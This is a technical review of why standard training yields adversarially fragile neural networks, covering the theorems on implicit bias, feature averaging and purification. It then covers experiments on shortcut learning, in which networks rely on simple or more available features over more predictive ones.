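Ilyas and colleagues analysed two classes with normal distributions, centred at μ and −μ and sharing a covariance matrix Σ. Their learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, and with enough data it recovers the true values. The choice of optimiser makes no difference because there is one best answer and the learner finds it. Any fragility must come from the data and the distance measure used to limit the attacker.

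Apart from constants, the learner's loss on a point is the squared distance from the centre of its class, counted in standard deviations. A deviation of 0.1 counts as 2 in a direction where the class has a standard deviation of 0.05, but only as 0.1 where the standard deviation is 1. The attacker moves the point to raise this loss, minus a penalty of C times the squared length of the move in ordinary units. In a direction with variance s, the best attack raises the average loss by

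(Cs/(Cs − 1))² − 1.

C has to be larger than 1/s in every direction, or the attacker could keep gaining by moving the point farther. Suppose C is 2 and the data have two directions with a total variance of 2. If each has variance 1, the loss rises by 3 in each, or 6 in all. If the variances are 0.6 and 1.4, it rises by 35 in the first direction and 1.4 in the second. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, the loss rises least when all the variances are equal. In that case, the distance the classifier uses and the distance that limits the attacker differ only by a constant factor.

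A second theorem gives the result of training against the attacker. The learner still finds the true centre, but it replaces each variance s with the larger value

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where a stronger attacker means a smaller λ. In the two-feature example from the first section, the robust feature had variance 1 and the fragile one 0.0025. With λ = 10 these become 1.19 and 0.117. The fragile feature's weight therefore drops from 40 times the robust feature's weight to about the same. Adversarial training treats every direction as noisier than it is, and this matters most where there was little noise to begin with. It also turns the classifier's gradient towards the line joining the two class centres, from an angle of 83° to one of 40° in this example. A third theorem establishes that adversarial training can have this effect, which Ilyas and colleagues connect with the observation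 that the gradients of robust networks make more sense to people.

A learner that maximises accuracy on such data must end up with the fragile rule. The model can't show what training would do if a robust rule were just as accurate.

### Nearly orthogonal points

Vardi and colleagues chose training data that a robust network can classify without error. The data consist of m points in d dimensions, all at distance √d from the origin, with labels +1 and −1. Any two points are nearly orthogonal, meaning their inner product is small compared with d. Randomly drawn points in high dimensions almost always satisfy this. Two orthogonal points on this sphere are √(2d) apart, so points from different classes are far from each other.

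The network has one hidden layer:

N(x) = Σ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the input and adds a number bⱼ, called its bias. It outputs the result if positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. The output weight vⱼ determines whether the neuron pushes the answer towards +1 or −1.

A robust network of this kind is easy to build by hand, with one neuron per training example. If the examples are orthogonal, neuron j gets vⱼ = yⱼ, wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d and bⱼ = −1. On its own example the weighted sum is 2, so the neuron outputs 1. On every other example the sum is 0 and the bias keeps the neuron off. When inner products between examples go up to c·d for some c below 1, slightly different values work, and Vardi and colleagues show that no perturbation of size up to (1 − c)/4 · √d changes any answer. In 10,000 dimensions, with c close to zero, the network withstands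 perturbations of about 25, while the examples are about 141 apart.

To find out what training produces, they use a theorem that Lyu and Li proved in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky extended in 2020. It concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and two common losses, the exponential and the logistic. The network must be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by α multiplies its output by a fixed power of α (here α²). Suppose that at some moment the network classifies every training example correctly and the loss is below a certain threshold. From then on the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles down. The limit is a stationary point of this problem:

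minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i,

where θ contains all the weights and biases. A solution gives every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side with the smallest possible weights. This is the same as having the largest margin for weights of a given size, so the problem is called the maximum-margin problem in parameter space. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions) but may not be the actual minimum. Only the direction of θ matters for robustness, since rescaling all the weights doesn't change which class the network chooses.

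Vardi and colleagues prove that every such stationary point is fragile. They assume that neither class is a vanishing share of the data and that

m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two examples. Then one perturbation in the direction Σ yᵢxᵢ, with a size of order √(d/m), is enough to flip all the training examples. The attacker subtracts it from the positive examples and adds it to the negative ones. If the points are orthogonal and m is a fixed fraction of d, this size stays constant as d grows, while the hand-built network's tolerance grows like √d. In 10,000 dimensions the theorem allows up to 3,333 orthogonal examples, for which √(d/m) is about 1.7. The proof leaves a constant factor unspecified, so 1.7 indicates only the order of magnitude.

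The proof depends on what the stationarity conditions imply about individual neurons. Each neuron's weights must be a combination of training examples,

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ,

where no λᵢ is negative, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is on for example i, 0 if it is off, and anything in between if it is exactly at its threshold. A neuron that pushes the output up therefore points towards positive examples and away from negative ones, and a neuron that pushes the output down does the opposite. Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, their contributions to the product of wⱼ with Σ yᵢxᵢ hardly interfere and all have the same sign. Subtracting a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ from a positive example therefore never raises the input to a neuron that pushes the output up, and never lowers the input to one that pushes it down.

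Some of the neurons that push the output down may be off at the start, and raising their input has no effect until they turn on. Vardi and colleagues show that none of them can be far below its threshold, so a short first part of the move brings them all to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the output through all of them. They also show that every training example has an output of exactly 1 or −1, so lowering a positive example's output by 2 is enough to bring it to −1.

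The result holds for any width and any starting weights from which training succeeds. The perturbation depends only on the training set, so the same one works against every network of this type that gradient flow could produce from that data. In the dispute described in the previous section, Ilyas and colleagues explained transfer by features that are useful on new data. But the perturbation in this theorem transfers even when the labels are random and nothing the network could learn would help on new data. Shared training data and a shared implicit bias are therefore enough for some transfer, though this doesn't explain transfer between networks trained on different samples.

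### Large margins and short distances

An example from Vardi and colleagues shows that a large margin and a long distance to the decision boundary, which go together in a linear classifier, need not go together in a network with a hidden layer. In 10,000 dimensions, let example i have the value 100 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere, with half the examples positive and half negative. The hand-built network fits these examples, and it still fits them if we halve the weights into each neuron and set all the biases to zero.

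| | Hand-built network | Network without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into neuron j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias | −1 | 0 |
| Output on positive and negative examples | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Smallest squared size of all weights | 20,004 | 200 |
| Perturbation that reverses a label | more than 50 | 2.8 |

The fourth row gives each network's smallest squared size under rescalings that leave its function unchanged. Such a rescaling multiplies a neuron's input weights and bias by some number and divides its output weight by the same number. Both networks have the same outputs on the training data, so the one without biases has by far the larger margin for its size. Most of the difference comes from the biases, because an input of length 100 needs only small weights to produce an output of 1, while a bias of −1 has to have size 1.

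Those biases make the first, hand-built network robust. An attack on a positive example in the second network can add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. Each of the 5,000 corresponding neurons was exactly at its threshold and now passes on 0.0004, and together they lower the output from 1 to −1. In the hand-built network, the same perturbation raises the input of those neurons from −1 to −0.9992, so they stay off. The maximum-margin objective penalizes the biases but does not reward the distance from the threshold that they create.

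(This example has as many points as dimensions, about three times what the theorem allows, so it illustrates the mechanism without being an instance of the theorem.)

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. They used up to d^1.5 examples, although for random data the theorem covers only about √d. In every case, at least 92% of the examples were within 10% of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much smaller than √d flipped the network's predictions on all of those examples. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. The theorem's limit on dataset size therefore seems to come from the method of proof, as they conjecture.

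### Networks that generalise and are still fragile

A network that merely fits arbitrary labels is not much like a useful classifier, and the first theorem covers only perturbations of training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed both limitations in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters, each normally distributed around its own centre and given a single label. The centres are nearly orthogonal and lie at distance √d from the origin. The training set needs only slightly more than k examples, enough to include some from every cluster, and may have many more than d.

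They prove that every stationary point of the maximum-margin problem classifies new examples correctly with high probability, however many surplus parameters the network has. The implicit bias thus prevents harmful overfitting. But they also prove that a perturbation of size about √(d/k), along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, flips nearly all new examples. A network with one neuron per cluster is also accurate, and it withstands perturbations of size √d/8. The gap between these two perturbation sizes grows with the number of clusters, so for a fixed number of clusters the theorem establishes at most a constant-factor difference.

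A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is more robust on the same data. If the clusters are tight, it is as accurate as the trained network on new examples, and changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √d. The data therefore contain enough information for a simple rule to be robust. Adding parameters would not fix the network either. Frei and colleagues cite results by Bubeck and co-authors suggesting that a network may need many more parameters than examples to fit data robustly, but the theorem by Frei and colleagues shows that having that many does not guarantee robustness.

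The direction of the attack is also a predictive feature. Frei and colleagues show that the sign of an input's inner product with the labelled sum of centres gives the correct class with high probability. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, this is a useful, non-robust feature once an attacker can move a point by more than about √(d/k). Yet it is a sum of robust features, since each cluster centre is a direction along which only a large perturbation could disguise one cluster as another. Removing the non-robust feature from this dataset would therefore remove robust ones too, unlike in the two-feature example, where the non-robust feature was a separate signal.

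### Feature averaging

The theorems so far describe the limit of infinitely long training and give little information about what the neurons learn before that limit. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed gradient descent with a finite number of small but nonzero steps. They used exactly orthogonal clusters, small random starting weights and fixed output weights. After enough steps, every neuron that pushes the output towards the positive class has weights close to a multiple of the sum of all the positive cluster centres, and every other neuron has weights close to a multiple of the sum of all the negative ones. The biases stay close to zero. The network classifies clean data almost perfectly, but its accuracy is almost zero under perturbations of order √(d/k).

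With 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 in each class, the attacker subtracts one hundredth of each centre of the correct class and adds one hundredth of each centre of the other class. These 100 steps are orthogonal and each has length 1, so the whole perturbation has length 10. A neuron that responds to only one cluster would lose a hundredth of its response, but a neuron that has summed the 50 centres of its class loses half. The neurons for the other class gain the same amount, which makes the responses for the two classes equal. The best possible classifier would withstand perturbations of length almost 71, half the distance between two centres.

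Labels determine whether this averaging happens. With only two labels, the loss does not reward the network for distinguishing clusters within a class. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore trained a similar network to predict each example's cluster, then summed the cluster probabilities within each class to get a two-class prediction. They prove that each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre and that the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d.

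Li, Pan and colleagues show that the finer labels do not force this outcome by constructing another network that identifies the clusters almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero, but is as fragile as the averaging network. Each of its neurons adds the centres of all the clusters in the class to its own cluster's centre. Gradient descent could have fitted the finer labels this way but did not, so an implicit bias affects the result in both cases, leading to a fragile network with two labels and a robust one with cluster labels.

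They tested the prediction on images by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two merged labels and another on the original ten, then combined the second network's outputs into a two-way answer. The second network was more robust. The same was true for handwritten digits grouped into odd and even. These results match the predicted direction, but ten labels are not enough to make a network robust, since the fragile CIFAR-10 networks in the previous section also learned from ten. Each of the ten classes may contain many clusters of its own, which would fit the theory, but the experiment doesn't test that.

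### Feature purification

A network can be fragile even when each of its neurons has learned a separate feature. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied data in which each input combines a few active features from a large set. Standard training gives the hidden neurons meaningful features, but it also adds small amounts of very many other features, which they call dense mixtures. They prove, for networks with one hidden layer, that these mixtures do little harm on ordinary inputs but make the network fragile to small perturbations.

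For example, a neuron might have weight 1 on its own feature and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. If an ordinary input has five of those others active, each at +1 or −1 at random, they change the neuron's input by only about 0.02. An attacker who shifts all 10,000 by 0.01 in the worst direction changes it by 1, enough to cancel the neuron's own feature. Limiting how much each coordinate can change does not help much when the neuron is sensitive to so many of them.

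Adversarial training removes most of the mixture and leaves the main feature in place, so Allen-Zhu and Li call the process purification. They prove that adversarial training makes the network robust against every perturbation of a size that fools a network trained the standard way, even when a simple one-step attack generates the training perturbations. They also prove that linear classifiers and certain other simple models can't be robust against perturbations of that size, however they are trained. A robust solution may therefore have to be more complex than an accurate one, which would make training less likely to find it if training favours simple functions.

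The feature averaging and feature purification theorems give different causes of fragility. In the averaging theorem, the neurons never separate the features, and changing the labels can fix that. In the purification theorem, standard training does find the separate features but leaves a residue that adversarial training can remove. In both cases, the data permit a robust network, but standard training produces a fragile one.

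### A different activation function

If the averaging comes from the way ReLU neurons respond to data, then changing the response might prevent it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed replacing ReLU with what they call a polynomial ReLU. For an input x of length 1, a neuron with weights w passes on

max(0, w·x) · cos(x, w)^(p − 1),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. With a larger p, the neuron responds much less to inputs that are far from its own direction.

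The value of p changes which way the neurons turn early in training. When the starting weights are very small, the neurons first change direction and only later grow. Min and Vidal show that during the first phase, each cluster centre of the matching class pulls on a neuron with a strength proportional to cos^(p − 1), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the neuron and the centre, provided the neuron responds to that centre. If a neuron has cosine 0.6 with one centre and 0.3 with another, the two pulls are equally strong at p = 1, but the nearer centre pulls four times as hard at p = 3.

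Their equations imply that the ratio of the larger cosine, a, to the smaller, b, grows at a relative rate of p(a^(p − 2) − b^(p − 2)). For p = 1 the rate is negative, so the cosines become equal and the neuron ends up pointing at the average. For p = 2 the ratio stays the same. For p > 2 the rate is positive, and the neuron turns towards whichever centre was nearest at the start.

In 2024 Min and Vidal proved that a classifier built from separate cluster centres is much more robust than one built from averages, but they only conjectured that training would find it. Their data have centres at distance 1 from the origin. The averaging classifier fails under perturbations slightly above 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters, while the classifier built from separate centres withstands perturbations of almost √2/2, or about 0.71. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal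 GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that training does find a robust classifier on data from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which consist of normally distributed clusters. If the clusters are tight and p is above 2, gradient flow on ordinary examples reaches a classifier whose tolerance is close to the largest possible.

The 2025 paper also shows that the most accurate classifier for these data is a nearest-cluster rule, which is almost as robust as any classifier can be. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, the most accurate classifier was fragile. Both models use normal distributions, but the classes in the Gaussian model differ along low-variance directions that a small perturbation can cross, while the clusters in the 2025 paper are too far apart for that. A ReLU network trained on the clustered data is fragile only because training does not find a rule that is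 both accurate and robust.

Some conditions of the proof are restrictive. It uses squared error instead of the usual classification losses. It also requires every centre to start with at least one neuron clearly closer to it than to any other centre of the same class. Random starting weights do not meet this condition in high dimensions, but Min and Vidal report that training from them still reached the robust classifier in their experiments. The starting weights do seem to need to be very small, since larger ones led to fragile networks.

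The gains on real data were less closely tied to the theory. In their 2024 experiments, Min and Vidal trained networks with one hidden layer to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using standard starting weights and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Robustness increased with p, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than with ReLU. If the proof described what was happening, the neurons would have learned individual digits, but they did not. Min and Vidal found that the hidden activations varied along more independent directions than in ReLU networks, and conjecture that this explains the improvement. They saw a similar gain on photographs from Caltech256, after grouping the 256 classes into ten and using a large pre-trained network to turn each photograph into a list of features.

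### How far the proofs reach

These theorems describe what happens as the number of dimensions grows, and they can require that number to be very large. For random points in 10,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues' condition on inner products allows only about a dozen training examples. Even without its unspecified constant, the bound on the perturbation is then about 29, which is no smaller than the 25 that the hand-built network withstands. Frei and colleagues' condition allows at most 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, even if the centres are exactly orthogonal and the clusters have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in each direction. Li, Pan and colleagues assume that d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰.

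The experiments suggest that the behaviour starts much earlier than the proofs guarantee. For example, Li, Pan and colleagues saw clear averaging after 100 steps with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions. Whether real images resemble orthogonal clusters is a harder question. The features a trained network extracts may resemble them, and several of the experiments use such features, but an attack on a photograph must also pass through the earlier layers.

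Infinitely small steps and infinite training time are another idealisation. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* gives an example of slow training in which a two-neuron network classifies the points −1 and 1, which have opposite labels. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, at 0, but from almost all starting weights the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps.

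The paper calls this prohibitively slow, which is true if the goal is the last few per cent of the best possible margin. The boundary's distance from 0, its ideal position, is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows like ln(t). If the numerator is 1, reaching a distance of 0.01 takes a denominator of 100, and therefore more than 10^40 steps. Reaching a distance of 0.1, which gives 90% of the best possible margin, takes a denominator of 10 and only tens of thousands of steps at ordinary step sizes. Such slow convergence could make a network somewhat less robust, but the effect in this example is much smaller than the fragility that the other theorems describe. Larger steps are harder to analyse. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) studies steps too large for gradient flow to approximate well, and identifies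 starting weights for which its convergence result fails.

Most networks in use are deeper than these and train with other optimisers. The maximum-margin theorem already covers deep homogeneous ReLU networks, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends it to networks in which rescaling the weights does not simply rescale the output. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives margin results for Adam and for Muon, a newer optimiser. But a margin theorem does not settle whether the network is robust. The fragility proofs also need each neuron's weights to be a sum of training examples, which holds when the network has one hidden layer and the size of the weights is Euclidean. If an optimiser favours small weights by another measure, the stationarity conditions change and the proofs have to be redone. In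 deeper networks, neurons after the first layer combine the outputs of earlier neurons rather than the training examples themselves.

In experiments reported in their 2025 paper, Min and Vidal trained several networks on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, data for which a nearest-cluster rule would have been nearly optimal. A ReLU network was still fragile at depth four, and so was a network that used tanh, a smooth activation function. A network that used the polynomial ReLU with p = 3 came close to the best possible robustness.

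## Experiments with features of known predictivity and difficulty

An experimenter who generates the training data can specify its features in advance, as in the proofs, and still train ordinary networks. The usual design puts two or more features into every example and sets how often each agrees with the label and how hard each is to extract. After standard training, the experimenter tests the network on examples whose features point to different labels, to see which feature it relied on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) includes this test in its definition of a shortcut, which compares two features by the network's performance on conflicting examples.

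If only predictivity matters, a network should rely equally on two equally predictive features, or the one it relies on more should vary from one random start to the next. If it relied more on the easier feature every time, that would be evidence against this view. To avoid circularity, ease must be measured independently of which feature the network relies on, and the studies below use several such measures. Most of their evidence concerns robustness to a change of setting, since a network that has ignored the intended feature fails once the easy one is no longer predictive. Shah and colleagues also study small perturbations.

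### Simple and complex boundaries

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The simplest feature is linear. Its positive examples have values from 0.1 to 1 and its negative examples from −1 to −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate across five separate intervals, so separating them takes four thresholds.

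In the main experiment, every example had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the linear feature. When Shah and colleagues randomised its values, the networks ranked positive and negative examples no better than chance. When they randomised all 49 slab features instead, the ranking stayed perfect. Raising the number of slab features to 249 made no difference. The networks could learn the slab features, since without the linear feature they reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. Convolutional and recurrent networks behaved the same way, as did networks with other optimisers and activation functions.

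Networks relied on the linear feature even when it was less predictive than the slab features. Shah and colleagues lowered its predictivity to 95% and combined it with perfectly predictive 7-slab features. Fully connected networks of six sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Randomising the slabs left these scores almost unchanged, while randomising the linear feature reduced them to 50%. Accuracy on the training examples was at least 98.4%, so the networks had memorised most of the examples that the linear feature gets wrong, although any one of the slabs would have classified all of them correctly.

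A version with images stacks a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with cars and the other pairs the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digit. The two features were not quite equal in practice, because GoogLeNet, one of the four, reaches only 95.4% accuracy at telling the cars from the trucks without the digits.

Shah and colleagues also prove a result of this kind for a network with one hidden layer. In their data, the linear feature equals the label, and the slab feature is 0 for negative examples and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, for positive ones. Each feature determines the label, but the slab feature is uncorrelated with it. Early in training, the gradient on a neuron's linear weight is therefore steady, while the gradient on its slab weight is roughly proportional to the slab weight, which starts close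 to zero. The slab weights have hardly moved by the time the linear weights have brought the loss near zero, and the linear weights end up larger by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The proof covers only this short run of training. It uses a loss that is zero for any example the network classifies with a margin of at least 1, so little gradient remains to increase the slab weights afterwards.

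Relying on one feature also makes a network fragile. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all the features would have a margin that grows like √d, because an attacker would have to change a large share of them. The trained networks depended on one feature, so a perturbation of fixed size could fool them in any dimension. Shah and colleagues found single perturbations that ruined accuracy across the dataset. On the data with one linear feature and many 5-slabs, 99.6% of such a perturbation's ℓ2 budget went into the linear feature, and on the stacked images 99.3% went into the digit. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were vulnerable to essentially the same perturbation, so a shared bias toward simple features may be another reason attacks transfer. This fragility comes from ignoring the other features, so it can arise even when the chosen feature is not faint, unlike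 in the account by Ilyas and colleagues.

### Colour, shape and texture

Counting straight pieces is impractical for most visual features. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) instead measured how well a linear classifier could recover each feature from the activations of an untrained network. Each image showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours, with one of ten textures. In both AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture.

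They then trained networks on images in which two of these features each determined the label. Both architectures favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. When the two features were colour and shape, shape was harder to recover from two of AlexNet's layers after training than before, even though it perfectly predicted the label.

Hermann and Lampinen also let one feature determine the label and varied how often a second feature matched the label. Training suppressed the second feature about as much when the correlation was high as when it was low. The second feature became slightly easier to recover than in the untrained network only when it matched the label in 90% of images.

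These results concern what a network encodes. Hermann and Lampinen also measured what it relies on, by testing it on data in which one feature no longer predicted the label. In each 32-bit input, half the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a difficult one, which depends on whether two particular bits differ. In training, the difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network relied on it when the easy feature was almost useless for predicting the label, but relied more on the easy feature even when that feature agreed with the label just 80% of the time.

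The 256 training examples were enough to identify the difficult feature. Sixteen bits form 120 pairs. The right pair agrees with the label on about 230 of the examples, and a wrong pair on about 128, give or take 8. A search through all the pairs would easily find the right one, but gradient descent doesn't search this way.

### Four perfect cues

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on up to four perfectly predictive cues at once. They adapted a clinical test in which people must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or some other property. The training images showed simple objects that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, and each of these properties alone identified the correct label out of three. The test images contained every combination of the properties. A network that follows only one cue scores 100% against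 labels based on that cue and 33.3% against labels based on any other.

Colour was the dominant feature in all three architectures, with a score near 100%. A fully connected network and a vision transformer used practically nothing else. A small ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking hardly varied over ten random starts. When Scimeca and colleagues stopped colour from predicting the label, scale became the dominant feature.

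They measured each cue's difficulty by the size of the smallest ResNet that could learn it with under 1% training error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet used the cues in the same order, although four cues are a small basis for a general rule.

Scimeca and colleagues also took a network that used orientation, shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the images in which all cues agreed. The larger the shift, the more the retrained network used colour. Networks that initially used colour kept using it even after large shifts. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that solutions based on simple cues fill more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to reach one.

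### Departure from the best classifier

The best possible classifier might also use the less predictive of two features, so a network's use of that feature isn't necessarily a mistake. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the best possible classifier for the same data.

Hermann and colleagues build each example from two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. Both are normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean whose sign is the label, and their correlation within a class is 0.6. The size of the mean sets the predictivity. A mean of 1.28 gives 90%, and a mean of 1.04 gives 85%. To make the example, they multiply each number by a scale factor, place it along its own random direction in 100 dimensions, and add the two vectors. A larger scale factor makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts. The intended feature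 is always 90% predictive, and the shortcut is at most 90% predictive.

To measure reliance, they test the network on a grid of 900 pairs of values. The reliance score is +1 if its answers follow only the shortcut, −1 if they follow only the intended feature, and 0 if they follow both equally. The shortcut bias is

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

If the shortcut is 85% predictive, the best classifier gives the intended feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. It is right 90.7% of the time, barely more than the 90% from the intended feature alone. Its reliance score is about −0.67, so the shortcut would dominate only in a network with a bias above 0.67. A network with a bias of 0.5 would still rely more on the intended feature.

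When two features were equally predictive, fully connected ReLU networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on the larger-scale feature, the shortcut, even if it was less predictive. Availability can therefore override predictivity, as Hermann and colleagues conclude, but the differences in scale were sometimes very large. In their experiment on depth, for example, the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the intended feature and a predictivity of 85%. The bias toward the shortcut rose as they added layers.

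The bias also depended on the activation function. Networks that compute only a linear function showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce it. Availability had an effect even when the features had equal scales. When Hermann and colleagues passed the intended feature through more layers of a random network than the shortcut before training, the trained networks favoured the shortcut.

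An analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives the same contrast. It predicts no bias for a linear network, but for a ReLU network it predicts greater sensitivity to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and mean. A shortcut with 85% predictivity would then need only 1.24 times the scale of a 90% predictive feature for the ReLU network to be more sensitive to the shortcut. The analysis gives the direction of the bias but little information about its strength. It approximates the behaviour of ReLU networks, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so small differences in scale might have almost no effect.

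Hermann and colleagues then replaced the two numbers with the colours of two shapes, placed at random positions in an image 224 pixels wide. The circle's colour was the shortcut, and the square's colour was the intended feature. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and made the circle up to five times as large as the square, measured in pixels. When the two colours were equally predictive, the bias towards the circle grew with its size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may help to explain why networks rely on them.

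### Parities in two architectures

Scale and size are only loosely related to how complicated a feature is to compute. In *Sometimes less is more*, Alasdair Paren uses parity, which is hard for gradient descent for well-understood reasons. Each feature consists of d bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. The network has to find out which half matters, and there are 6 possibilities for 4 bits, 924 for 12 bits and 705,432 for 22 bits, so longer parities are less available. Finding only some of the relevant bits doesn't help, because the parity of a smaller group is unrelated to the answer. Paren lowers a feature's predictivity by making it give the wrong answer in a chosen share of examples.

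The study compares a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of plain fully connected layers, with a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. With 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, each reliably learned a single perfect parity of up to 16 bits. More data helped the MLP, which managed 22 bits from 80,000 examples. The transformer got worse with more data unless it also trained for longer, as its results for 18 bits show:

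| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, steps scaled with data | Test accuracy, steps scaled with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 240,000 | not run | not run | 100% | 100% |

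At 8,000 examples, both schedules use 10,000 steps, so the gap between 75.7% and 70.5% gives an idea of how much the results vary by chance. With few examples and many repetitions, the transformer memorised the training set. With many examples and a fixed number of steps, it failed to fit even the training set, so the problem was slow learning. Scaling the steps with the data fixed this problem for 18 bits, and with 240,000 examples the transformer also learned 20 bits perfectly. At 22 bits it reached only 70.2%.

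The pattern reversed when a feature was noisy, meaning that it sometimes gave the wrong answer. The MLP tended to memorise the exceptions, while the transformer more often learned the underlying parity. Paren concludes that transformers are less sensitive than MLPs to low predictivity and more sensitive to low availability. However, the models differed in more than architecture, as the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning rate and more regularisation.

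Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, had already found that transformers handle some kinds of noise well. They randomly flipped input bits during training and tested on clean inputs. At modest noise levels, the median transformer learned majority votes over three or five bits better than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older recurrent design. But on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, transformers usually learned the wrong function. When inputs are noisy, the most accurate prediction rule is often simpler than the function that produced the labels, and the transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on the noisy data. The failure therefore comes from the data as well as from simplicity bias.

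Paren's experiments with several features test more directly whether ease or predictivity determines which feature a network learns to use. In one, an 8-bit feature with 85% predictivity competed with another feature of 6 to 12 bits, whose predictivity ranged from 50% to 100%. With 80,000 or more training examples, both architectures always learned to use the more predictive feature, but the transformer needed the longer training schedule. A network can therefore learn to use a less available feature if it predicts better and the network has enough data and training time.

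Another experiment combined five weak features, each 60% predictive, with one perfect feature of up to 14 bits. A majority vote among the weak features is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training set almost perfectly but struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more. Each could learn a 16-bit parity when it was the only feature.

Crowding out by the easy features does not seem to fully explain why the networks failed to learn the hard one. If it did, the easiest weak features should have done the most harm, but they did the least. When the weak features had only 2 bits each, both architectures failed only once the perfect feature reached 14 bits. Longer weak features fill the input with more varying bits, 20 or 30 instead of 10, and the network has to find the relevant ones among them. This alone could make the perfect feature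 harder to learn.

In the last experiment, the five features ranged from a 4-bit feature with 60% predictivity to a 12-bit feature with 100%. Paren arranged the features' errors so that some examples could be classified only with the harder features. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer scored about 78%, far above the best MLP. With much more data, the MLPs scored higher than the transformer, but no network came close to 100%.

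### Checks on natural images

Features in photographs and text may not differ in difficulty the way planted features do, since they aren't passed through a random network and few of them resemble a parity. Hermann and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on Waterbirds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label, varied the predictivity of the background, and trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images in which the bird and background indicated different labels fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. They found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict the label "attractive" and the competing feature was whether the person was smiling.

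This result only shows that predictivity doesn't explain the networks' behaviour. Calling the background "more available" labels what is left unexplained. Stronger evidence comes from changing image properties that should affect availability. Hermann and colleagues enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background, removed the background's colour or fine detail, and added noise to it. Networks trained on these images relied more on the bird. The same held for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with only its last layer retrained, though pretraining also reduced reliance on the background.

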